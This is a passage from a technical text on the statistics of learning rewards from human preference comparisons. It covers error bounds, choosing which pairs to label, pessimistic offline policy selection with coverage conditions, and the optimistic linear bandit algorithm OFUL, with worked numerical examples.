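The proof uses strong convexity, which means the loss curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. Let ℓ be the average loss per comparison, and let Δ = θ̂ − θ* be the error.

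1. The Hessian of ℓ is at least γΣ everywhere in the allowed set. Moving from θ* to θ̂ therefore raises the loss by at least ⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ.
2. Since θ̂ minimises the loss, the move cannot raise it at all. Hence (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩, which is at most ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹) times ‖Δ‖_(Σ+λI).
3. The gradient at θ* is an average of n independent noise terms, each with mean zero and size at most 1 times a feature difference. A concentration inequality bounds the square of its norm by a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.
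4. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ leaves an error of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n)/γ. The λB² term comes from adding λI to the norm, because two parameters of length at most B are at most 2B apart.

For features of length at most 1, the lemma as printed has γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)). This is correct for single ratings but not for comparisons, whose score gaps range from −2B to 2B. The proof in the paper's appendix uses the correct value, γ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)), which is 1/κ for comparisons. The correction roughly halves γ for B = 1 and divides it by nearly 150 for B = 5.

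With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring C and λ, the bound requires 118,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 when B = 1, and about 600 billion when B = 5. Large-sample theory requires far fewer. The Fisher information is at least γnΣ, so the average squared error is at most about d/(γn), which has one factor of 1/γ instead of two. For B = 5 this gives 22 million comparisons, and that many are needed only if every comparison has the largest possible gap. The bound has the extra factor because its proof combines the smallest possible slope with the largest possible noise. But the variance of a comparison equals the slope of the link, so the labels are nearly noiseless where the loss is flat.

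A sharper interval for a single direction uses the Fisher information itself. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, adopt one from earlier work on logistic bandits. For a direction v, it bounds the error of ⟨θ̂, v⟩ by

2.4 ‖v‖_(I(θ*)⁻¹) √log(2(2 + m)/δ),

where m is the number of distinct feature differences in the data. No worst-case slope appears. With ten perpendicular directions and δ = 0.05, the interval extends six standard errors to either side. The catch is that every direction in the data must first be known fairly precisely. In this example that takes about 6,000 labels per direction if all the comparisons are near-ties, and about 225,000 in a direction where the gap is 5. The interval also requires that the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels.

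All these bounds concern directions that the data cover. The data-weighted norm of the error can be small even when the error is large in a direction that the data do not cover. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward may pick one in such a direction, which is why pessimistic policies are used.

### Rankings and pairs

If labellers rank K answers, the learner can maximise the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole ranking, or split the ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit them as if they were separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Splitting is legitimate in the sense that the expected gradient of the split loss is zero at θ*, because under the Plackett-Luce model each pair, taken alone, follows the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to θ*.

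But the pairs from one ranking are not independent. If a labeller ranks a above b and b above c, then a beats c automatically, so the third comparison adds no new evidence. Zhu and colleagues show that using the full likelihood of the ranking gives an estimate with smaller variance in large samples than splitting the ranking into pairs. Their finite-sample bound is worse for the full likelihood, with an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root, which they attribute to their analysis of it being loose.

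When all K answers have equal scores, splitting each ranking into pairs requires 6.5% more rankings than the full likelihood for the same precision when K = 4, and 14% more when K = 9. A bigger danger is that the error bars will be too narrow. In the same equal-score case, software that treats the pairs as independent understates the variance by a factor of (K + 1)/3, which is 1.7 for K = 4 and 3.3 for K = 9.

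Simulations by Zhu and colleagues show the same pattern. They drew the features and θ* from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and used between 10 and 500 rankings, with K = 4 and K = 9. Both estimates improved with more data. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was larger for K = 9. They report the errors only as curves.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Answers are easy to generate but expensive to label, so it helps to choose carefully which pairs to label. In optimal experimental design, this means choosing how often to query each available pair. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. An A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the estimated weights, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance.

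For linear feedback these aims partly coincide. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, a D-optimal design also reduces the largest value of ‖x‖²_(M⁻¹) over all available feature vectors x to exactly d, where M is the average of xxᵀ under the design. After n ratings, the variance of every estimated score is then at most gd/n. With d = 10, g = 1 and n = 1,000, no score has a standard error above 0.1, however many actions there are. Finding the best whole-number allocation of a fixed number of ratings is a hard combinatorial problem, but good approximations exist.

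A simpler rule is to query the pair whose feature difference ψ the data cover least, as measured by the largest ‖ψ‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹). Zhu and colleagues suggest this rule for pure exploration. It does not account for the link function.

With numeric ratings, more extreme features are always more informative. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) shows that this is not always true with a logistic link. For a linear model with one variable and an intercept, the D-optimal design puts half of the trials at each end of the allowed range. For the logistic model, it puts half at a score of −1.54 and half at 1.54, where the probabilities of a yes are 0.18 and 0.82, if the range extends that far.

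Comparisons have no intercept, so with a single weight w, a feature difference x carries information x²σ′(wx) about w. This is largest when the score gap wx is 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. If w = 5, a difference of 1 gives a gap of 5 and information of 0.0066, while a difference of 0.48 gives a gap of 2.4 and information of 0.0176, which is 2.6 times as much.

Choosing the pairs with the closest rewards is no better as a rule. A pair of answers with a feature difference of length 0.1 and a reward gap of 0 gives information of 0.0025, while a pair with a feature difference of length 1 and a reward gap of 2 gives 42 times as much. Shen and colleagues conclude that good queries combine a large difference in features with a moderate difference in reward. They compare a query with a very large difference in reward to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.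 With several features, a query can often meet both conditions, because two answers can differ greatly and still have equal rewards if their strengths offset each other.

The best labeller can also depend on the pair. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which labeller j prefers the better answer with probability σ(bⱼ · gap), where a larger bⱼ means a more reliable labeller. If the learner knows that one labeller has b = 2 and another has b = 1, the first labeller's choice on a near-tie provides four times as much information as the second's. At a gap of 2.5, the less reliable labeller's choice provides 2.6 times as much, because the more reliable labeller's choice is nearly certain in advance.

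All of these calculations use θ*, which the learner is trying to find, and a wrong guess can greatly increase the number of trials needed. In the one-variable example of Atkinson and Woods, the design that is optimal for a slope of 0.5 has an efficiency of only 5.7% if the true slope is 2, so it needs about 17 times as many trials as the right design. Designing for a slope of 2 when the true slope is 0.5 is a milder mistake, with an efficiency of 42%. When in doubt, it is safer to choose comparisons that are too close than too lopsided. The usual remedies are to average over a prior distribution for θ*, to guard against the worst plausible value, or to work in stages, re-estimating θ* after each batch of labels.

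### How many labels good choices can save

*Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that, for yes-or-no classifiers, active learning needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning in favourable cases. For example, binary search can find a threshold among 1,000 positions with ten noiseless labels. Preference labels are noisy, and near-ties take many more of them to settle. The estimated gap is two standard errors from zero after about 20 labels when the true gap is 1, but only after about 1,600 when it is 0.1.

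Zhao and Jun start from this difference. Their learner has a fixed pool of pairs and must work out which answer is better in every one of them. D-optimal and G-optimal designs look only at the widths of the confidence intervals, and so continue to query a pair after its interval has moved clear of zero and the winner is already known. Zhao and Jun propose to query the pair with the largest value of

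(half-width of the interval) − |estimated score gap|,

which is how much the interval still has to shrink before it excludes zero.

They prove how many labels this saves in a simple case with d pairs, whose feature differences are perpendicular and have length 1. The gap is 1 in all but one pair, where it is a small number ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, always querying the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels, and their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and requiring two standard errors of evidence, the widest-interval rule takes roughly 200,000 labels and theirs takes roughly 3,600.

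For general pools they analyse a more elaborate algorithm that works in rounds. The main term of its label count is proportional to

ρ* = min over designs of max over pairs z of ‖z‖²_(H⁻¹)/⟨z, θ*⟩²,

where H is the Fisher information per label under the design. They also prove a lower bound for every method that is reliable on all logistic problems. The two match up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the largest score gap, about 0.6 if gaps are at most 1 and about 19 if they reach 5. The full guarantee is weaker than this comparison suggests, because it includes a warm-up phase whose length grows like d² and is inversely proportional to the smallest slope of the link in the pool. And since the confidence interval is invalid for pairs chosen in the light of earlier labels, the algorithm finishes by labelling its chosen pairs all over again.

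Ordering every pair may also not be the right goal. In the example, nearly half of the 3,600 labels are used to order a pair whose rewards differ by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all answers, not just pick the best one, but they leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, address that question for Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their measure of success is the expected reward of the final policy minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They prove that for n labels the shortfall from the best achievable value is, up to constants, at most

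tr( F Σ_D⁻¹ )/n,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix Σ_D averages the outer products of the feature differences over the pairs that the design D selects, and F measures how strongly the optimal policy responds to a change of the parameter in each direction. A lower bound of the same form, averaged over a prior distribution for θ*, holds for every estimator. The best design therefore spends more labels on the directions that matter to the policy. If F has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and each label measures one of the two directions, an even split gives a trace of 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Giving three quarters of the labels to the first direction gives 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, which saves a fifth of the labels.

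Since Σ_D does not include the slope of the link, saturation affects only the constants, and the criterion is a less reliable guide when score gaps are large. The criterion also depends on θ*. Han and colleagues replace θ* with the parameter of the reference policy, which is available before any labelling, and prove that the resulting loss vanishes as the two parameters approach each other.

They tested this version on synthetic data that followed the linear model, with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 candidate answers per prompt. At every budget it had the smallest average shortfall, 4% to 44% below that of an existing D-optimal method and 58% to 61% below that of a method that relies on the current model's estimated rewards. Sampling pairs in proportion to how likely the reference policy was to produce them did poorly, and this is close to what happens when developers label the model's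 own outputs. The linear model may not hold for language models, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests whether active selection improves on random choice in that setting.

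## Choosing a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Developers often use offline learning, in which they collect all the comparisons before training, so the learner cannot collect more comparisons where its estimates are uncertain. The obvious method is to fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood and then greedily choose the answer with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. The resulting policy can be bad even if the estimated rewards are accurate on average over the data.

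### Why the highest estimate misleads

Suppose people have compared two answers, A and B, with the same baseline answer. A's estimated advantage over the baseline is 0.9, from 10 comparisons, and B's is 0.6, from 1,000. A near-even comparison carries information of about 0.25, so the standard errors are 1/√(0.25 × 10) = 0.63 for A and 0.063 for B. The root-mean-square error over all 1,010 comparisons is only about 0.09, because nearly all of them involve B. The greedy learner picks A, even though A's estimate is much less certain. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate leaves −0.36 for A and 0.47 for B, so choosing by these lower values selects B.

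The problem gets worse when there are many answers to choose from. Suppose a hundred answers are all exactly as good as the baseline, and people compare each one with it ten times. There is a 66% chance that at least one answer wins nine or more of its comparisons, in which case the greedy learner picks an answer with an estimated win rate of at least 90%.

Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, r̂ for the estimated reward and π̂ for the greedy policy. For any other policy π,

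J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

The first term on the right is the amount by which the estimate undervalues π, and the second is the amount by which it overvalues π̂. The learner chose π̂ because its value under r̂ was high, so the second term tends to be large. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a version of this split to motivate a conservative estimate of the reward.

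### Scoring each policy by its worst case

Pessimism means judging each policy by a lower bound on its value. The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. Estimate θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Build the confidence ellipsoid, which contains every θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ β. As before, Σ averages the outer products of the feature differences in the data. The radius β is the error bound for comparisons, C√(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).
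3. Score each policy by its lowest value in the ellipsoid. If φ_π is the average feature vector of the answers that π gives, the score is

   Ĵ(π) = min_θ ⟨θ, φ_π − v⟩ = ⟨θ̂, φ_π − v⟩ − β‖φ_π − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹),

   where v is a reference vector that the analyst chooses. (The closed form ignores the limit B on the length of θ.)
4. Return the policy with the highest score.

In the example, v would be the baseline's features, and subtracting two standard errors is step 3 with a particular radius.

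Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the suboptimality of the returned policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

2β · ‖φ_π* − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹).

To prove this, suppose the ellipsoid contains θ*, and measure all values relative to ⟨θ*, v⟩. The returned policy has value at least equal to its score, because θ* is one of the parameters in the minimum. Its score is at least that of π*, because the algorithm picks the policy with the highest score. The score of π* is below its true value by at most 2β‖φ_π* − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹), because θ* and the worst-case parameter both lie within β of θ̂.

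The bound does not depend on errors about any other policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states more generally that a learner that maximises lower confidence bounds loses value only by underestimating the optimal policy. It therefore needs enough data only on the best policy (single-policy coverage), while the usual guarantee for a greedy learner needs enough data on every policy (all-policy coverage). The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data cover the best policy badly but a decent one well, the learner does nearly as well as the decent one.

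Caution can lead the learner to choose a worse answer. If answer A really is better than the baseline by 0.9 and B by 0.6, choosing B loses 0.3. An online learner such as LinUCB favours actions with wide intervals because it can try them and correct its mistakes, but an offline learner never gets new data.

### What the coverage term measures

The factor ‖φ_π* − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹) in the bound is the coverage term. Suppose φ_π* − v has length 1 and λ is negligible. If every comparison measures exactly this direction, the term is 1. If only 1% of them do and the rest are perpendicular to it, Σ has the value 0.01 in this direction and the term is 10. The learner then needs a hundred times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee.

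The reference vector v matters because comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards. In the earlier example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the comparisons provide no information about the first weight, so Σ has 0 and 1 on its diagonal. With v = 0, the coverage term of the first action is about 1/√λ, which is 100 for λ = 0.0001 and grows without limit as λ shrinks. Setting v = (1, 0) makes φ − v equal to (0, 1) for that action, and the term is then at most 1. Subtracting the same vector from both actions' features does not change which action is better.

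The choice of v can still change which policy the pessimistic algorithm returns. A policy whose average features equal v has a score of 0, and the algorithm ranks another policy above it only if that policy does better even in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. If v is instead the average feature vector of the policy that produced the data, and that policy is among the candidates, the returned policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data whenever the ellipsoid contains θ*.

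A stronger condition, uniform coverage, requires the data to cover all d directions. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) replaces it with a bound on the relative condition number, which compares the covariance of the feature differences under the policies of interest with their covariance in the data. This number can be finite even when the data miss a direction, as long as those policies do not differ in that direction either. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses the same number to bound suboptimality for linear rewards.

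### A dataset on which the greedy policy never recovers

In Theorem 3.9, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and four actions. The true parameter is θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data consist of n − 1 comparisons between a₁ and a₂, which measure the second weight, and a single comparison between a₂ and a₃, which measures the first. a₂ wins that single comparison with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. If it does, the maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is almost always positive, so a₁ looks better than a₄ and a₂ looks better than a₃. The greedy policy therefore picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. Its expected loss is about 0.27 for large n, and the theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

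The pessimistic learner avoids this. Suppose v = 0, so a₃ scores 0, and the penalty is two standard errors. One comparison leaves a standard error of at least 2 on the first weight, so the penalty for a₁ or a₂ is at least 4. In the proof, θ has length at most 2 and its weights sum to zero, so no estimated reward here can exceed 1.63, and a₁ and a₂ always score below a₃. The learner typically stays with a₃, losing 0.1, until about 1,600 comparisons have established that the second weight is positive, and then switches to a₄. Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the pessimistic policy loses at most C log(1/δ)/√n.

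They also simulated this problem 100 times at each sample size n, from 10 to 500. As n grew, the data-weighted error of the estimate shrank and the pessimistic policy improved, but the greedy policy stayed poor.

The example is extreme because the dataset compares a₂ with a₃ only once, however large n is. If 1% of the data compared this pair, a dataset with n = 10,000 would include a hundred such comparisons, and a₂ would almost never appear better than a₃. Greedy choice has no guarantee under single-policy coverage, but it may do well on a dataset with broad coverage.

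### Why no method can avoid the coverage term

Let Λ be an upper limit on the coverage term of the best policy, with v = 0. Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.10 that for every learner, some problem within this limit leads to a suboptimality of at least

cΛ√(d/n),

where c is a constant. The result requires d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ². Ignoring constants, with d = 10 a suboptimality of 0.1 takes 4,000 comparisons if Λ = 2 and 100,000 if Λ = 10.

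The hard problems have d/3 equally common prompts with three answers each. The third answer has a reward of 0, and the first is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second. Most comparisons are between the second and third answers, and only a share 2/Λ² are between the first and third. Each prompt receives 3n/d comparisons, of which 6n/(dΛ²) involve the first answer, so the standard error of its estimated reward is about 2/√(6n/(dΛ²)), or 0.8Λ√(d/n). If the first two answers' rewards differ by about this much, the learner picks the wrong one on a sizeable fraction of prompts.

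The upper and lower bounds agree in d, n and Λ, but κ multiplies only the upper bound. The parameters in the hard problems have length at most 1, which keeps κ small, so the theorem does not settle whether saturation must worsen an offline learner's guarantee by the full factor of κ.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a related limit for a target policy that multiplies a starting policy's probabilities by exp⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩ and rescales them. Their coverage number C compares the covariance of the features under the two policies. When the data come from the starting policy and n is large, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the target and the learned policy is at least of order C/n in the worst case, for any method. In their construction, C grows like e^R,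 where R bounds the distance between the two policies' parameters; e^R is about 150 for R = 5 and 22,000 for R = 10. The limit does not apply to a learner that can collect new comparisons from its updated policy.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

If people compare trajectories in a Markov decision process, the learner can run the same algorithm with a trajectory's total features φ(τ) in place of φ(x, a). Then φ_π is the expected value of φ(τ) under π. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form (Theorem 5.2), assuming that the learner knows the transition probabilities, which it needs to calculate φ_π. But κ can be very large. If features have length up to 1 at each of ten steps and B = 1, total scores can differ by 20, and κ is about 485 million.

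Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop both the linear reward and the known transitions. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. It then returns the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution μ of trajectories, which plays the part of v. To measure coverage, they write e(τ) for the difference between the true reward of a trajectory and the reward that some candidate function assigns to it. The coefficient for a target policy π is the largest value, over all candidate functions, of

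( E_π[e(τ)] − E_μ[e(τ)] ) / √( E_data[(e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹))²] ),

or 0 if that is negative. The numerator is the error about the target policy, and the denominator is the error on the pairs in the data. For linear rewards the coefficient, with the average in the denominator taken over the observed pairs, is never larger than the coverage term of Zhu and colleagues, and the sample complexity matches theirs up to logarithms. If the transitions are unknown, the algorithm also takes the worst case over plausible transition probabilities, and the bound gains a second term for how well the data cover the target policy's states and actions.

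### Whether the data must cover whole trajectories

Coverage coefficients are often ratios of probabilities. The trajectory ratio is the largest value of P_π(τ)/P_data(τ) over all trajectories τ. The state-action ratio is defined the same way, but over individual state-action pairs. Suppose that at each of H steps, the target policy always takes a certain action and the data policy takes it half the time. Then the state-action ratio is 2, but the trajectory ratio is 2ᴴ, which is about a million for H = 20.

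Zhan and colleagues prove that a small state-action ratio does not guarantee that a good policy can be learned from comparisons, even if the reward is a sum over steps. Their example has one state and two actions, and only the last two steps matter. In one possible world, the first action earns 1 at each of these steps and the second earns 0; in the other world, the rewards are swapped. Every trajectory in the data takes each action once in the last two steps, so its total reward is 1 in both worlds. Each comparison is therefore equally likely to favour either trajectory, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the worlds. The best policy in each world earns 2. Any policy's shortfalls from the best in the two worlds add up to 2, so it falls short by at least 1 in one of them.

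*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) reaches the more favourable conclusion that state-action coverage is enough, up to factors polynomial in H and a constant for the range of rewards. The results are compatible because Jia and colleagues assume that the data came from a Markov policy, in which each action depends only on the current state. No such policy could have produced the data of Zhan and colleagues, where the last action is always the opposite of the one before. A Markov policy that chose each action with equal probability would repeat the same action in half of all trajectories. In one pair in eight, one trajectory would then use the first action twice and the other would use the second action twice. The trajectory that repeats the first action would win 88% of these comparisons in one world and 12% in the other.

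The key lemma of Jia and colleagues concerns errors that cancel within a trajectory. If f is the error in the reward of a step, and f(τ) is its sum over a trajectory, then

E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ C · H³ · (state-action ratio) · E_data[f(τ)²],

up to logarithms. An overestimate early in a trajectory could in principle hide an underestimate later. But under a Markov policy, what happens before a given state is independent of what happens after it. If the errors before a frequently visited state varied a lot, the later errors could not track them, and the total error would vary too. A small total error therefore forces the partial sums to be nearly constant at every such state, and the target policy mostly visits such states if the state-action ratio is small.

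The gain appears only at longer horizons. With a ratio of 2 per step, and ignoring constants, the lemma's factor is 2,000 for H = 10, which is larger than the trajectory ratio of 1,024. For H = 20, the factor is 16,000, while the trajectory ratio is about a million. When a language model writes one token at a time, the state includes all the text so far, so the last state and action determine the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues note that the two kinds of coverage then essentially coincide.

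The basic version of their result for comparisons requires all-policy coverage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) requires coverage of only the best policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the main term of its suboptimality bound is of order H²√(C/n) times a factor that depends on the comparison model, where C is the state-action ratio of the best policy. Ren and Xie prove that the H² is unavoidable when the label is the noisy total reward of one trajectory. Reaching a suboptimality of ε from such totals takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, while the known lower bound with a reward label at every step is of order H³/ε².

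These results rely on the reward being a sum. Ren and Xie also consider a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds, with one label per trajectory for overall success. Even with deterministic transitions and a state-action ratio of at most 2, a learner needs at least 2ᴴ⁻² trajectories (about 262,000 for H = 20) to guarantee an expected suboptimality below 1/8. Almost every trajectory in the data fails, and the labels don't show which step went wrong. Zhan and colleagues likewise prove that the trajectory ratio is unavoidable when the reward can be any function of the trajectory.

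Comparing single actions by their long-run value avoids the trajectory problem but makes pessimism harder. Zhu and colleagues explain that such comparisons give confidence bounds for the optimal Q-function, but a pessimistic algorithm needs bounds on the value of every policy. Zhan and colleagues instead use a greedy policy and assume that the best action is rarely nearly tied with another. Their method needs data that cover the states the best policy visits, and one of the two actions compared must range over all the alternatives.

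*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites a report that, during language model training, the average ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and under the original model exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. It concludes that a learner is unlikely to find the optimal policy from a dataset collected in advance. Linear rewards require less of the data, because an answer that never occurs in it is still covered if other answers provide information about the same feature directions. Kim and colleagues point out that a measure of feature coverage may be much smaller than the largest probability ratio.

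### The cost of computing a pessimistic policy

The pessimistic policy is feasible to compute when rewards are linear and each prompt has a short list of candidate answers. If policies may randomise, the learner can exchange the maximum over policies and the minimum over parameters. It then finds the θ in the ellipsoid that minimises the best achievable value, max_π ⟨θ, φ_π − v⟩. This is a convex problem in d variables, because a maximum of linear functions is convex. Evaluating the objective requires finding the best answer to every prompt under the current θ, which takes 3,200 inner products for 200 prompts with 16 candidates each. The set of all possible answers is far too large to search this way.

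A simpler method penalises each answer separately, choosing the one with the highest ⟨θ̂, φ(x, a) − v⟩ − β‖φ(x, a) − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹). This is more cautious than necessary, because errors on different prompts can cancel. If a policy's features differ from v by (0, 1) on half of the prompts and by (0, −1) on the other half, its average value relative to v is certain, but the method still applies a penalty on every prompt.

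For general reward functions, Zhan and colleagues describe finding the policy with the best worst-case performance as computationally hard. They suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty on rewards that fit the data badly. Ren and Xie's algorithm uses such a penalty. It alternates between finding a reward and value function that fit the data but make the current policy look bad, and shifting the policy towards actions with higher estimated value. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents APPO as the first method for offline trajectory comparisons with guarantees on both data and computation, though APPO assumes a bounded trajectory ratio.

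Some alternatives take less computation by building the caution into ordinary training. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) shows that a supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, can act as an implicit form of pessimism when added to preference training. Zhu and colleagues see a similar role for InstructGPT's penalty on moving away from the original policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that pessimism requires a demanding optimisation at every step, and proves that greedy choice can be enough when the objective includes such a penalty and the data have suitable coverage.

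## Online learning with linear rewards

A learner that chooses actions as it learns can collect ratings that a fixed dataset lacks, but some of the actions it tries will be poor, and these add to its regret. This section uses the simplest feedback, a numeric rating y = ⟨θ*, φ⟩ + ε. The link is the identity, so every curvature constant is 1 and saturation cannot occur.

### Why the learner has to explore

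Suppose θ* = (0.5, 0.8) and the learner can play either (1, 0) or (0, 1). It plays (1, 0) first and gets a positive rating. This rating gives no information about the second weight, so ridge regression leaves the estimate of that weight at exactly 0. A greedy learner therefore keeps playing (1, 0) for as long as its estimate of the first weight stays positive. It loses 0.3 in expected reward per round, or 3,000 over 10,000 rounds, and never gathers the data about the second weight that it needs to correct the mistake.

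A learner can find the best action through random trials, but if it sets aside a fixed share of its rounds for them, it keeps losing reward at a constant rate after the best action is clear. To do better, it has to explore where its uncertainty could still change its decision, which requires confidence intervals that remain valid on data it chose itself.

### Confidence intervals for self-chosen data

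In online learning, the noise in earlier ratings influences which actions the learner rates next, which violates an assumption of ordinary regression theory. Suppose two actions both have an expected reward of 0.5, with standard normal noise. The learner rates each once, drops the one with the lower rating and plays the other from then on. The dropped action's only rating is the smaller of two draws, which averages −0.06, and no later rating corrects it.

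Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, point out that several earlier papers overlooked this dependence, among them the 2010 paper on the Yahoo! panel. Their remedy is a bound on the accumulated noise S_t = Σₛ εₛφₛ, the sum over the first t rounds. They assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian with level R, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every round t simultaneously,

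‖S_t‖²_(V_t⁻¹) ≤ 2R² log( √(det V_t / λᵈ) / δ ),

where V_t = λI + Σₛ φₛφₛᵀ as before. The name "self-normalised" refers to the matrix V_t, which measures the noise and is built from the same features. The proof has three steps.

1. Fix a vector ν and define M_t(ν) = exp( Σₛ [ ⟨ν, φₛ⟩εₛ/R − ½⟨ν, φₛ⟩² ] ). Each round multiplies M_t(ν) by a factor whose expected value is at most 1, because the learner settles on φₛ before the noise εₛ occurs. How it settled on φₛ makes no difference. The mean of M_t(ν) is therefore at most 1.
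2. Nobody knows in advance in which direction the noise will build up, so average M_t(ν) over vectors ν drawn from a normal distribution with covariance I/λ. The average still has a mean of at most 1, and the Gaussian integral works out to √(λᵈ/det V_t) · exp( ‖S_t‖²_(V_t⁻¹)/(2R²) ).
3. A positive quantity whose mean is at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ (Markov's inequality). Taking logarithms gives the bound. To cover all rounds at once, apply the argument at the first round where the bound fails.

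*Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses the same averaging step for a single fixed round.

Adding the bias from the ridge penalty gives a confidence ellipsoid ‖θ − θ̂‖_(V_t) ≤ β_t with radius

β_t = R √( 2 log( √(det V_t / λᵈ) / δ ) ) + √λ · B.

For d = 10, R = B = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the radius is at most 9.7 after 10,000 rounds. If the data were fixed in advance, normal theory would give a radius of 4.3 for one given round, so allowing for data that the learner chooses roughly doubles the width of the intervals. An earlier formula from *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback* (Dani, Hayes and Kakade, 2008) gives a radius of about 500 for the same values.

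### The optimistic algorithm, line by line

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call their algorithm OFUL, short for "optimism in the face of uncertainty" in linear bandits. It repeats three lines, and does not need to know T:

1. Over all actions available this round and all parameters in the current ellipsoid, find the pair (φ_t, θ̃_t) with the largest inner product ⟨θ, φ⟩.
2. Play φ_t and observe the rating y_t.
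3. Add φ_tφ_tᵀ to V and y_tφ_t to b, then recompute θ̂ and β to get the next ellipsoid.

In the first line the learner chooses a parameter along with the action, so it judges each action by the most favourable parameter that the data still allow. For a given φ, that parameter yields a score of

⟨θ̂, φ⟩ + β‖φ‖_(V⁻¹),

and the learner plays the action with the highest such upper bound. This is the selection rule of LinUCB. It is also the pessimistic score of the offline learner with the sign of the penalty reversed. The set of available actions may change from round to round in any way, including in response to earlier choices.

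Suppose λ = 1 and, for simplicity, hold the radius at 1. The learner has played (1, 0) nine times, with ratings that add up to 5, and has never played (0, 1). V has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so the estimated rewards are 5/10 = 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). The widths ‖φ‖_(V⁻¹) are 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 and 1. This gives upper bounds of 0.82 and 1.0, so the learner plays (0, 1) despite its lower estimate.

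If the rating is 0.8, the second estimate rises to 0.4 and its width falls to 0.71, so the upper bound is 1.11 and the learner plays (0, 1) again. If the rating is 0.2, the estimate is 0.1 and the upper bound is 0.81, just below the 0.82 for (1, 0), so the learner returns to (1, 0).

### Why the regret grows like d√T

Let w_t be the width ‖φ_t‖_(V⁻¹) of the action played in round t, using the value of V before that round, and suppose that every ellipsoid contains θ*.

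**Optimism bounds each loss by the width.** The best action's true value is at most ⟨θ̃_t, φ_t⟩, because the learner maximised over a set that includes the best action paired with θ*. The loss in round t is therefore at most ⟨θ̃_t − θ*, φ_t⟩. Both parameters lie within β of the centre of the ellipsoid, so the loss is at most 2βw_t. A learner can lose a lot in a round only by playing an action with a wide interval, and it learns a lot from playing such an action.

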